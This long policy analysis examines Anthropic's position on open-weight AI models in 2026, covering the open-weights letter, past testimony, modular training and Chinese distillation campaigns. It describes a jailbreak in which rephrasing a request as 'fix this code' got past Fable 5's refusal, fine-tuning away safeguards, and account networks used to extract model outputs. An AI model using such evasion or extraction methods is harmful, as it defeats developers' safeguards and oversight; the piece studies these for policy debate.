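News outlets drew opposite conclusions from the post. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) put the two companies on the same side, which is accurate about blanket bans, since Nvidia's new security alliance had also opposed them that Monday. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, thought Amodei had "subtly undermined" the letter by turning to chips, distillation and tests. She was also skeptical of the signatories, who in her view all had a business interest in preventing a ban. Axios gave the same reading as Masnick, without the accusation, and summed up Amodei's aim as regulating the "chokepoints" that determine how powerful open models can become.

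The signatures are a poor guide to what the companies wanted from Washington. According to The Decoder, OpenAI was reportedly still lobbying against open weights after signing the letter. If so, Anthropic had been more candid in public about its position than OpenAI, which got credit for its support. PPC Land raised a separate problem for Anthropic, which was asking for mandatory tests while in court against the administration that would run them.

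The post did not end the criticism. *How Anthropic Became the AI Industry's Black Sheep* (Bokhari, 2026), published in *The American Conservative* on 17 August, still treated the company as the letter's most conspicuous non-signatory. Anthropic added little to its case. When Axios asked for comment two days after the post, the company referred the reporter back to it.

Anthropic did sign another appeal that week. On Tuesday 28 July it joined more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, in a petition for the US government to help develop tools to "deliberately pace" frontier AI. The petition concerns the speed of development, not open weights, and is closer in aim to Amodei's post than to Nvidia's letter. On 12 September, in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company and asked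 governments to require the same of its competitors.

Gold (2026), a software engineer, answered that essay the same day with the opposite proposal in *An open letter to Dario*. Gold wanted a law requiring companies to publish the weights of any model they offer to the public, including Fable, and argued that this would slow the race more than evaluators could. Anthropic has not taken up the idea. By early December 2026 it had not signed the open-weights letter, and there was no sign that it had released the weights of any Claude model. Amodei's July post was still online at the end of November, unchanged except for an edit on 28 July that credited the modular training research to both Anthropic and AE Studio.

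## What Anthropic had said about open weights before

Amodei wrote in July that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", and added that anyone who had read his past writing should know he saw little use in such bans. Public statements by Anthropic and Amodei on open models go back to 2023. In some they only warn about the models, and in others they ask for rules that the models' developers would find hard to meet. They do not ask for a ban in any of them, although Amodei came close in Senate testimony in 2023.

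### Tests before release, 2023

The earliest relevant document is the *AI Accountability Policy Comment*, which Anthropic sent in June 2023 to the NTIA, the Commerce Department agency for telecommunications and internet policy. Anthropic proposed a risk threshold based on what a model can do. Developers would have to halt deployment of any model that exceeded the threshold without adequate safeguards. Outside experts would have to attack every advanced model before release to find its weaknesses. Anthropic also suggested that the government could explore tracking exports of model weights above a certain capability level.

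The rules Anthropic recommended did not single out open models or ban them, but two details would have burdened open releases. Anthropic wanted auditors to be able to fine-tune a model to see how it would behave if a bad actor retrained it. It also thought that removing a classifier could justify a new audit if the model's test results changed dramatically. Users of an open model can fine-tune it and remove its classifiers, so auditors following this advice would have judged it largely by what it could do without its safeguards.

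On 25 July 2023 Amodei appeared before a Senate subcommittee. *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (Amodei, 2023) says that bad actors might get a dangerous AI system by building one, stealing one or repurposing an open-source model. He wanted new models to pass safety tests before release and accepted that this might slow AI development substantially.

Near the end of the hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal raised open source and Meta's Llama models. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio wanted the government to define which systems were dangerous and make sure developers evaluated them before release. He also repeated a colleague's question about whether anyone would allow open-source nuclear bombs if nuclear bombs were software. Amodei said he strongly shared Bengio's view, but that there was room for small and medium-sized open models and the risks of those released so far were "relatively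 limited", according to the transcript published by Tech Policy Press. He thought releasing larger ones was "going down a very dangerous path", because developers cannot control them after release. He wanted the large companies releasing them to have different obligations from small developers, but did not say what those should be.

That day, Amodei also agreed with Blumenthal that developers of risky systems should be able to shut them down, and said there should be a way to recall a model if the tests turned out to be wrong. This proposal would have been harder on open models than a safety test, because nobody can recall published weights. A strict version would exclude every open model it covered, even harmless ones.

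In his written testimony, he also urged Congress to secure the AI "supply chain" and warned that trained systems could escape through theft or "uncontrolled release". The only remedy he proposed there was stringent cybersecurity for companies that store such systems. In the hearing, though, he used "uncontrolled release" to describe the publication of large open models. Together, these statements are the closest he came to asking the government to stop such releases.

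### California's SB 1047

In 2024 the NTIA asked for comments on open model weights and received 362. The Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA’s AI Open Model Weights RFC* lists responses from Meta, Google and Microsoft but none from Anthropic. The list is a selection, so Anthropic may have submitted a comment that it leaves out.

Anthropic took part in the debate over SB 1047, a California bill on models that cost more than $100 million to train. The bill required developers to adopt safety plans and let the state sue them over inadequate plans before any harm occurred. In July, Anthropic (2024) told the legislature that it would support the bill only with amendments. It wanted companies to decide what went into their plans, and it wanted the state mainly to punish companies that failed to publish a plan or lied about it. It also wanted to abolish a proposed state agency,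 partly because of worries that the agency might harm start-ups and independent developers. Under its proposal, a developer would still share liability if a poor plan contributed to a catastrophe, even if someone else had misused the model.

Anthropic did not mention open weights, but this liability would most affect companies that publish them. Anthropic argued that a laptop maker cannot realistically stop a terrorist from using its product, whereas an AI developer can train a model to refuse. A developer of open weights can do this too, but cannot stop users from removing the refusals. Under Anthropic's proposal, that developer could have shared liability for a catastrophe if its plan did not adequately address this possibility.

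Legislators adopted many of the amendments. On 21 August Anthropic (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain of this. The AI Alliance, a group that promotes open AI, still objected to "undue burdens" on open-source development. The bill did not target open source, but it required developers of the largest models to build in a shutdown control. According to Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024), the Alliance said the bill did not explain how this would work for open models, and feared that the rule could freeze open-source AI at its 2024 level, although no model was yet large enough to qualify. Anthropic did not address the shutdown rule in either letter. Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

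### The "red herring" remark, 2025

Amodei called open source a "red herring" in a podcast interview in July 2025. Fortune (2025) connected the remark to Nvidia's support for open source and explained it by saying that nobody can read a language model like source code. A fuller transcript from The Singju Post shows that he was talking about competition. The interviewer, Alex Kantrowitz, had asked whether customers might replace Anthropic's models once open ones were good enough. Amodei replied that he cared only whether a rival model was better at the things that mattered, and that the openness of DeepSeek's model had made no difference. He added that customers would still need someone to run such large models for them.

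He was not discussing regulation, so the remark is neither a call for restrictions nor a warning about risk. It is also compatible with what he told the Senate, because openness may matter a great deal to someone trying to prevent misuse even if it doesn't matter to a customer choosing between two models.

### The essay and the policy paper of 2026

Amodei's essay "The Adolescence of Technology" followed in January 2026. In the July post, he summarised it as a warning about the two dangers he considered when judging a ban, and did not mention any proposal in it to restrict open models. But he wrote that summary while defending himself against the charge that he wanted a ban.

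In *2028* (2026), a policy paper of 14 May about competition with China, Anthropic wrote that Chinese labs often publish the weights of models with both peaceful and dangerous uses, and that once they do, "safeguards that do exist can be removed". It said criminals and hostile states could then use the models for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. A commenter quoted this passage in an online discussion of Trump's executive order of 2 June, while accusing Anthropic of lobbying for a ban on open source.

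The passage supports an argument that a close race with China would make companies and governments less careful. Anthropic said that only three of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results as of the previous year. It also cited a government test in which a DeepSeek model, under a common jailbreak, complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. That test measured how well developers had protected their models against a jailbreak, which is a separate problem from publishing the weights.

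Anthropic made three recommendations, and none would restrict the publication or use of open weights:

- The government should stop Chinese labs from getting American chips through smuggling or foreign data centres, and tighten controls on chipmaking equipment.
- It should deter distillation, for example with a law making clear that "distillation attacks" are illegal, and help American labs share information about them.
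- It should promote exports of American AI.

The words "Restrict model access" in the heading of the distillation recommendation refer to Chinese labs' access to American models, not to Americans' use of Chinese models.

Anthropic did want to limit the spread of Chinese models, though. It hoped for a future in which Chinese AI companies would not compete for customers outside "a narrow group of autocracies". It feared they would win customers with cheap models that organisations could run on their own premises, which is a large part of the appeal of open weights. Anthropic wanted to prevent this by slowing Chinese developers and selling more American AI. It did not propose forbidding anyone to use the Chinese models.

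### How a threshold can act as a ban

A law banning open-weight models would stop developers from publishing any weights, even those of a small model that only translates recipes. A capability threshold would apply only to models with dangerous abilities, and a company that found a reliable way to make such a model safe could still publish it.

Suppose Congress forbids companies to release any model that gives an untrained person substantial help in making a dangerous virus. A company builds a model that knows enough to help but has learned to refuse. The model passes testing as a website service with classifiers but fails as a download, because the testers first fine-tune away its refusals. The company may therefore sell access to the model but not publish its weights, although the law never mentions open weights.

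At first the law might affect only this model. Two years later, models built for coding or for summarising medical papers might contain as much knowledge about viruses, because models in general have improved. Each would fail the threshold for the same reason if released for download. Companies could still publish older and weaker models, but not one that competed with the best closed models, so start-ups could no longer get an up-to-date open model.

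The law may still be right, since preventing a pandemic would justify losing a good deal of openness if the Ohio model really could help someone start one. But legislators would be deciding the future of open models when they chose the threshold, even if they thought they were only regulating viruses. The law firm Mishcon de Reya examined Anthropic's July proposals and found the company's cybersecurity concerns credible, but warned that restricting access may favour large AI companies.

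Anthropic told the NTIA in 2023 that computing power was only a stopgap measure and that regulators should test what models can do. A threshold based on size would be cruder, because it would also catch harmless large models.

### Modular training

Amodei answered in July that any extra risk from open models "should emerge from testing, rather than be decided in advance". For a model like the Ohio company's, the test result is predictable unless the developer can make the weights themselves safer. Amodei thought the modular training research by Anthropic and AE Studio might make that possible.

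*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called GRAM, short for gradient-routed auxiliary modules. A developer can keep a model from learning virology by removing the subject from its training data, but it then has to train a second model if it also wants to sell a version to vaccine researchers. Four sensitive subjects allow 16 combinations of permitted and withheld knowledge, and training a separate frontier model for each would be far too expensive.

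GRAM is meant to achieve much the same result in one training run. A language model learns by predicting text, measuring its error and slightly adjusting its weights. GRAM adds an extra set of weights, called a module, for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on a virology text, only the virology module changes. The knowledge collects in that module, which the developer can later switch off or delete. The researchers tested this on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised computer code. With a module removed, the model behaved roughly like one trained without that subject's data.

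Roland and colleagues presented GRAM as a way to control which users get which abilities, which suits a closed model. After Amodei's post, AE Studio promoted it as a way to make open releases safer, because a developer could delete the dangerous modules before publishing the weights. If the Ohio company did this, testers who removed the model's refusals could find little dangerous knowledge, and the model might pass their tests.

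No one knows whether this would work for a frontier model. The largest model tested in AE Studio's *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) had 5 billion parameters, less than a five-hundredth as many as Kimi K3. Anthropic called the results preliminary, and said it had not used GRAM in any of its production models and was not sure it ever would. The work was less than three weeks old when Amodei cited it.

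AE Studio says in its newsletter that the removal held even when attackers tried to train the knowledge back in. That is encouraging, but deleting a module does not remove a model's ability to learn. A well-funded group could collect virology papers and train the model further on them, and a more capable model might look up the missing facts or work them out. A serious test would need to measure how much time and money it took to recover the knowledge.

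### How far the record supports the denial

Amodei's claim, taken literally, holds up. Neither he nor Anthropic asked the government to forbid open-weight models in any of these public statements, and in 2023 he told senators that the benefits of smaller ones might outweigh their risks. The public record cannot show what Anthropic told officials in private.

He was less accurate when he wrote in the same post that he and Anthropic had "consistently advocated for" mandatory testing. In 2023 he wanted new models to pass tests before release. A year later Anthropic opposed letting California enforce detailed safety standards before any harm had occurred, because nobody yet knew which standards worked. But it told Newsom that stricter rules might make sense in two or three years, so its support for mandatory tests in 2026 was not a complete reversal.

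The denial also leaves out that Amodei's proposals would probably block some open releases. Since 2023 he has wanted powerful models to pass safety tests and has doubted that open ones can keep their guardrails, so he must have expected this effect. He told the senators that releasing open models with guardrails that were harder to circumvent was "a much harder problem" and that they should challenge open-source advocates to solve it. By 2026 two Anthropic researchers had worked on GRAM, which is modest evidence that the company would like some capable open models to pass such tests.

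## Did Anthropic make the letter's argument in June?

In its June statement, Anthropic made about half of the letter's argument. It argued that other public models could do what had alarmed the government, and that defenders used the ability every day. Anyone defending open weights can use both points unchanged. But Anthropic also argued that Fable 5 was safe to sell because the company could watch for attacks and shut them down, which no developer can promise once the weights are public.

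The Next Web accused Anthropic of inconsistency on 27 July, hours before Amodei's reply. "Restricting one category of capable model does not remove the capability," the site wrote, because a restriction binds only the people who obey it. When Fable 5 went offline, a company's security team lost a tool, while a criminal could switch to another model. If Washington banned Chinese open-weight models, Airbnb would have to replace Qwen, while a criminal would keep the copy already on their computer. Anthropic had complained about the restriction on Fable 5, so it seemed that it should also complain about a ban on Chinese models.

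Events after the shutdown strengthen the charge. The next day the Chinese company Zhipu released GLM-5.2 and, as The Next Web noted, pointed to the shutdown as proof that American models were unreliable. Zhipu's shares rose 33%. Hugging Face later used GLM-5.2 to investigate its break-in. The model was weaker at hacking than the best American models, so it did not replace everything Fable 5's users had lost, but the June order could not restrict it.

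### The June statement and the letter, claim by claim

| Claim | Anthropic's June statement | The open-weights letter | How close they are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defenders need capable models | Defenders use the ability in question every day | Defenders need models comparable to those attackers use | Close |
| The capability is available elsewhere | Other public models, including GPT-5.5, can find the same flaws | Attackers already use advanced AI; the signatories compare no models | Loose |
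| A bad precedent would do wide damage | Recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would halt new releases across the industry | Premature restrictions would stifle competition or drive innovation overseas | Same worry, different damage |
| The government should be able to block a release | Yes, through a fair and transparent process set out in statute | The signatories reject prohibition and propose no power to block | Opposed |
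| The developer can monitor and withdraw the model | Anthropic relies on this | The signatories concede that the developer loses control | Opposed |

Anthropic and the signatories both counted the loss to security teams as a drawback of restriction. Anthropic was defending one modest ability, reading a body of code and fixing its flaws, but the signatories went further and wanted defenders to have whatever attackers have.

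Both also feared restrictions that reach too far, which has happened before in export law. In 2013 the countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement on export controls, added "intrusion software" to their list. Katie Moussouris, the security executive who read Amazon's findings on Fable 5, later helped renegotiate the rule for the United States. She recalls in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the wording was so broad it also covered reporting software flaws and responding to attacks. Exemptions for defensive work took years to win. Alex Stamos, who organised the security experts' letter, thought the June order would have a similar effect. He told Axios that officials had "set a precedent that American models can't do defensive security research".

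### The argument about people who follow the rules

Neither document states The Next Web's central point, that a restriction disarms only those who obey it. Anthropic wrote in June that other models had the same ability, but did not add that attackers would continue using them. The signatories wrote that attackers use advanced AI, without saying that a ban would leave attackers' access unchanged. Readers can infer The Next Web's conclusion from either text in one step.

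The security experts and their allies had taken that step in June. According to Defense One (2026), the signatories of the experts' letter wanted security teams to have AI to find and fix flaws "faster than our adversaries". They also said that Chinese models could produce the results that had worried officials. Edgard Capdevielle, chief executive of the security company Nozomi Networks, wrote in an email to SC Media that "while defenders are bound by policy, attackers are not." Moussouris wrote that the controls harmed defence "while doing nothing to impede attackers", since the United States could not reach foreign and open-weight systems.

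The Next Web had also made the argument in its own voice in June. Its article *100 cybersecurity experts say banning Fable 5 hurts defenders more than hackers* pointed out that adversaries could use open-source alternatives, foreign models or older techniques. Six weeks later, the site compared Anthropic with the open-weights signatories and credited both with a case that others had stated better.

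The clearest version of the argument from anyone at Anthropic came in July, when Amodei opposed a ban on American companies' use of Chinese models, partly because it would not stop criminals. His version favoured the users of open models. It was The Next Web's argument, applied to the restriction that had prompted the open-weights letter. The site could not have known this when it made the charge, and Constantin, who covered Amodei's reply for the site the next day, did not return to the comparison.

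### What only a closed developer can promise

Anthropic gave two reasons in June for leaving Fable 5 on sale. One was that the jailbreak added nothing to what people could get elsewhere. The other was what the company calls defence in depth. It expected people to find jailbreaks, so it tried to make most of them narrow and the universal ones very hard to produce. It would then monitor use closely enough to catch and stop a successful attack. Anthropic kept customers' data for 30 days for this monitoring and admitted that the policy "carries real costs for us with customers".

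All of this depends on requests passing through Anthropic's computers, so none of it would have worked if Anthropic had published Fable 5's weights. Anthropic said the strategy made Fable 5's risks "comparable to the risks of existing models already deployed across the industry", a claim it could not have made if people could download the model.

The signatories rely instead on outside researchers, who could well develop better safeguards than one company would alone, but an attacker would not have to use them.

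The two texts differ just as much over government power. Two days before the June order, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed letting officials have a dangerous model's release "blocked or reversed", much as regulators can ground an unsafe aircraft. He wanted to limit the power to four risks (cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that speeds up the other three) and to protect companies from political favouritism. In its June statement, Anthropic repeated the general principle and complained that the order did not meet it.

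A regulator can reverse the release of a closed model by telling the developer to switch it off, but nobody can reverse the publication of weights. Anyone who thinks a government must be able to undo a release therefore has a reason to keep the most dangerous models closed, and Anthropic held that view before either dispute began. The signatories proposed no such power. The security experts were somewhere in between, asking for democratic rule-making and transparent enforcement that gives a company time to fix a problem, which implies that someone will have the authority to enforce the rules.

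### Whether defenders gain more than attackers

Anthropic's two statements about defenders are harder to reconcile. In June the company stressed that defenders used abilities like Fable 5's every day. In July Amodei denied that broad access "necessarily helps defenders more than attackers" and thought the opposite was at least as likely. Forlini singled this out as a direct disagreement with the letter over cybersecurity.

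Both can be true, because defenders can use a tool every day while attackers get more out of it. But Anthropic gave defenders' daily use as a reason to leave the model on sale, which is persuasive only if the model helps defenders more than attackers. The June case must therefore differ from the July one in some relevant way.

Amodei's own example suggests that the difference is between biology and computer security. He had already drawn this distinction in January in *The Adolescence of Technology*, where he argued that biology favours attackers because a virus spreads by itself. He was more hopeful about cyberattacks because he thought defence might keep up with attack if people invested in it properly. In April Anthropic wrote, in a passage quoted by the link blog skybrian, that it expected defence to dominate in the long run, although the transition "will be fraught". In a footnote to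 the June essay, Amodei said severe biological risks might be much harder to manage than cyber risks because attackers have such an advantage.

There is independent support for treating computer security differently. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) notes that defenders design the networks they protect, can watch what happens on them, and outnumber attackers, who have to get through every layer of defence. A population facing a new virus has few of these advantages. The paper also predicts that AI will strengthen some features of the balance and weaken others, so defenders cannot count on keeping their lead.

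Amodei's example about viruses does not settle the matter, however, because the passage in Nvidia's letter about defenders and attackers is only about cybersecurity. Unless he agrees with the signatories that broad access favours defenders in computer security, he needs another reason to reject their claim, and he did not give one in the post.

A better explanation is how much each model adds to what attackers already have. In June, attackers could get the ability at issue from several other models, so taking Fable 5 away deprived defenders of a good tool without stopping attackers from getting that ability. In July, Amodei was worried about "sufficiently capable models" that could do things no other available model could. Broad access to such a model gives both attackers and defenders new abilities, and the advantage goes to whichever side can use them faster.

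This also explains some of the difference between biology and hacking. Many people already have both the skill and the desire to break into computers. Amodei argued in January that few people have both the skill and the desire to release a plague, and that a capable model could supply the skill. Anthropic's tests in mid-2025 suggested that models might already double or triple the chance of success in several relevant areas. A model could therefore add a great deal of risk in biology even if it taught experts nothing.

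Anthropic's conduct fits this explanation. It sold anyone models that could repair code, but gave only selected organisations access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary of its June proposals, recommended that government and industry develop safeguards together "so that cyber capabilities can be shared broadly". Anthropic favoured broad access with safeguards and was doubtful about it otherwise.

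The June order also covered Mythos 5, which Anthropic says finds and exploits software flaws more effectively than any other model. The company therefore could not defend Mythos 5 by pointing to equally good alternatives. It could have argued that only vetted defenders had access, but it made no separate case for the model in its June statement.

### The marginal capability test in three cases

The marginal capability test weighs what a new model or jailbreak adds to the best tool an attacker can already get against the burden a restriction would place on everyone else. None of the parties has published ratings for the three cases below. The ratings here are inferences from public test results, and they may differ with a different choice of existing tool.

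The Fable 5 jailbreak gave attackers almost nothing new. According to Luta Security, the researchers gave several models open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to "review the code for security issues" but complied when asked to "fix this code". In several steps, partly by hand, the researchers then turned the output into scripts that test the repairs. The results revealed no new way into a real system, because the known flaws were already public and the planted ones existed only in the test. Attackers could also get the same help by downloading Kimi K2.7, which Anthropic found could do everything Amazon had documented.

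Defenders, meanwhile, lost the whole model, and CyberScoop expected the eventual fix, a new classifier, to make Fable 5 even harder to use for defensive work. On this evidence the recall fails the test. That would change if the same technique could have drawn much more out of Fable 5 than Amazon's researchers got, which the public evidence does not rule out.

How much an open model below the frontier helps attackers depends largely on what it is compared with. British and American government testers found Kimi K3 far behind the strongest American models at hacking, so it adds nothing if those models are the baseline. But an ordinary attacker cannot use them freely, because classifiers block most hacking requests. The best tool an attacker could simply download in June was GLM-5.2, and K3 beat it, so K3 gave attackers somewhat more capability than they had before.

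Banning American companies from using K3 would not have taken that help away from criminals, and it would have deprived start-ups of a cheap way to build products. The ban therefore fails the test, and Amodei also opposed it. An American developer that published an equally capable model after K3 would pass, since attackers would gain nothing from a second one.

An open model with Mythos-level abilities fails if it is the first of its kind. Suppose a developer had published one in April 2026, when Anthropic was limiting Mythos Preview to Project Glasswing. On Anthropic's account of the model, attackers could not have found equal help anywhere else. Defenders would have gained the same abilities, but also much more work. In May Anthropic reported that Project Glasswing's progress now depended on how fast people could verify, disclose and patch flaws, rather than on finding them. An attacker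 needs only one unpatched flaw, so giving both sides the model on the same day would probably have favoured attackers until the patches caught up.

The cryptographer Bruce Schneier disputes the premise. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he wrote that it was "just not true" that Mythos found flaws better than other models, and complained that almost none of the flaws had been patched. If he is right, publishing such a model would have been less dangerous than Anthropic feared, so there was less reason to withhold it. But Schneier was writing about finding flaws, while the government testers measured how well models turn known flaws into working attacks. The strongest closed models were far ahead of K3 at that.

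By September the answer had changed, because Zhipu's newest open-weight model roughly matched Mythos Preview at building exploits. Once attackers could download that model, another of the same strength added little to what they could do, so a release that failed the test in April could pass it in the autumn. Awkwardly, one reckless release makes the test easier to pass for every later developer.

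The test also doesn't account for mistakes, which developers can correct in closed models but not in open ones. It would be reasonable to require a wider margin of safety from open models, even when they get the same score as closed ones.

### Consistency, convenience and the missing signature

Anthropic's positions are mostly consistent. It opposed both the June recall and a ban on American companies' use of Chinese models because neither would stop attackers. Its reluctance to see very capable models published predates both disputes and follows from its reliance on monitoring.

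In June Anthropic judged a jailbreak by what it added to existing tools. It has not said whether the mandatory safety tests that Amodei asked for in July should also measure marginal capability, discounting dangerous capabilities that anyone can already download. If they should, an American company could have published a Mythos-level model once Zhipu had done so. If they should not, Anthropic would be denying open developers an argument that it had used for its own product. It could justify the difference by arguing that it can correct its mistakes and they cannot, but it has not made that argument.

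Both positions suit Anthropic's business. In June it treated the availability of other models as a reason to put its own product back on sale, and in July it counted the permanence of published weights against competing products. The Next Web called the distinction coherent but "extremely convenient". Axios pointed out that OpenAI and Google depend on the same closed business model, so the distinction would suit them too.

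The argument's convenience for Anthropic is a good reason to check it, but doesn't make it wrong. Anthropic had also acted on its belief in safeguards before it needed them in a dispute about open weights. It had drawn complaints about data retention, and Amodei wrote in January that classifiers against biological weapons took up close to 5% of the cost of running some models. These burdens are evidence that Anthropic was sincere, though they may be small compared with what it would gain if regulators kept the strongest open models off the market.

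Anthropic could stand by its June statement without signing the letter, because nothing in the statement implies the letter's claims that openness may be one of the most important paths to safety and that protections should follow demonstrated harm. In the statement, Anthropic had accepted a government power to block releases, which is hard to reconcile with waiting for harm. Its June argument committed it to opposing a ban on American companies' use of Chinese models, since such a ban would restrict only law-abiding users. Amodei opposed such a ban on 27 July, three days after the letter appeared.

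Anthropic could still have signed with reservations, as Amazon did, because the letter didn't require anyone to publish anything. Forlini suggests that OpenAI, which did sign, may have been worried about the government dictating which models companies can offer, since it had to work closely with officials before it could release GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic had raised much the same worry in June, after officials took Fable 5 off the market.

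## Distillation, chip exports and Anthropic's commercial interest

Critics most often explained Anthropic's missing signature as an attempt to protect its business. Amodei denied this, but two of the three measures he proposed in July, a crackdown on distillation and tighter chip controls, would slow Chinese companies that offer cheaper alternatives to Claude. If those companies are copying Claude on a large scale, Anthropic also has a legitimate complaint against them, apart from its commercial interest.

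### How to copy a model through a paid service

Developers build a language model in two stages. Pre-training on a huge amount of text gives it broad knowledge. Post-training then teaches it to write working code, operate other software and reason through long problems. Post-training is expensive partly because the model has to attempt each problem many times before it finds solutions worth learning from. A company with access to a stronger model can train its own on the stronger model's solutions instead. The investment firm Sequoia Capital says this turns costly discovery "into a cheaper learning problem".

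The method works even on a small scale. In 2024 researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had a second OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Reuters found the project in a review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, which AsiaOne published as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method was appealing because the result of one expensive query could be reused many times. A company using the method still needs a good model to start from and chips to train it on, and the copy does not acquire all of the original's abilities.

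Anthropic does not sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, so Chinese developers go through resellers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how these resellers spread requests over large networks of fraudulent accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the developers' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one took its place.

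One typical distillation prompt tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning, which may look innocent on its own. Anthropic becomes suspicious when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Some prompts give Claude a finished answer and ask it to write out the reasoning that might have led to it, because a model learns more from worked solutions than from answers alone. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against criteria, which produced the scores it needed to train a model by trial and error.

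### Anthropic's accusations

Anthropic published its first figures on 23 February, when it accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts between them. On 10 June it wrote to Senators Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, the senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, about a larger campaign by operators affiliated with Alibaba. That campaign ran from 22 April to 5 June through almost 25,000 accounts, according to *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026). Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters.

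| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What the company wanted, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, graded answers, and replies to political questions that would satisfy Chinese censors |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, computer vision and the use of software tools |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use |
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | Software engineering and the ability to carry out long tasks |

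Such campaigns are hard to spot because each account's traffic can look normal. In the Alibaba campaign, accounts averaged about 26 requests a day, no more than a busy programmer might send. DeepSeek, the best known of the four, had by far the smallest campaign, but its 150,000 exchanges were still 30 times the number of answers the Shanghai researchers started with.

Anthropic said it had traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched data from Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It did not publish the underlying records. Its American competitors reported similar behaviour. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions. According to Lawfare, Google reported a 100,000-query attack on its Gemini models. Both companies have the same commercial reason to complain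 as Anthropic, but they were describing what they had seen on their own systems.

Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, objected to the phrase "distillation attacks". bayesiansapien's *The Distillation Panic* (2026), a summary of his essay, says he thought Anthropic was conflating a training method that every lab uses with the abuse of accounts. But Anthropic had called distillation "widely used and legitimate" and said it distils its own models. Lambert had better grounds for worrying that the phrase was driving bills and investigations aimed at American companies that build on Chinese models.

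### Did Moonshot copy Fable 5?

On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Fable 5 to develop Kimi K3. He said the company had built an internal platform that switched between ways of reaching American models to avoid detection. CyberScoop's *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable* notes that he did not explain how the government knew. The day before, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had told Fox Business that the United States could sanction companies whose models were "stealing from our great companies". He later wrote that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table".

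Many researchers doubted the accusation because the June shutdown left Moonshot with less than three weeks of access to Fable 5 before it unveiled K3. They thought this was too little time to distil Fable 5 and train a model of K3's size, according to Shopifreaks' *White House tech policy chief accuses Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic's Fable* (2026), which relayed a TechCrunch report.

This is a strong objection to the claim that Moonshot built K3 mainly from Fable 5, but a weaker one to the claim that Moonshot used Fable 5 at all, because a company can finish pre-training first and add another model's answers near the end. A company can also switch sources quickly. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

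Independent observers thought distillation's contribution was limited. Lambert wrote that it had helped K3 "at most to a relatively small degree". Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who favours chip controls, was surer that copying had taken place. He wrote in *On Kimi K3 its capabilities and related discontents* that distillation from Claude, probably largely from Fable, was clearly part of the explanation but "nothing close to the whole story". He thought that K3's size accounted for much of its improvement and that its results were roughly in line with the earlier trend in Chinese models.

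Mowshowitz also passed on a theory about why K3 was much weaker at hacking than at ordinary coding. Fable 5 refuses most hacking requests, so a company copying it would get few examples to learn from. If that is right, Fable 5's safeguards limited what Moonshot could take, which makes distillation from it less dangerous than Anthropic suggests. But a model that learns to reason about code from Fable 5 will also learn something about finding flaws.

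China's Commerce Ministry rejected the accusation and also pointed to the short time between the releases. It complained that American companies distil Chinese models too, according to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, a translation by Georgetown University's CSET. At least one American company, Thinking Machines, has used a Chinese model this way. It generated early training data for its Inkling model with Kimi K2.5, according to Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026). However, Moonshot had published K2.5's weights, and Sequoia describes this as a legal route, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to train competitors.

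### How much distillation explains

The September advisory from the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA made a case against Moonshot that did not depend on Fable 5's release date. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the agencies dated Moonshot's extraction from Claude and GPT models to mid-2025. They also named DeepSeek, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu), and said Z.AI had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026.

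The agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' development strategy, CyberScoop reported. They argued that DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for training a model left out the cost of the data it had obtained through distillation. They were more cautious about Beijing's role, writing only that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". A Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the advisory as an attack on China's development.

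Reuters reported in November that officials and people in the industry disagreed about how much distillation had helped Chinese models narrow the gap. An American official said the government considered industrial-scale distillation the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The Shanghai researchers had warned that relying too heavily on distillation could leave developers dependent on other companies' breakthroughs.

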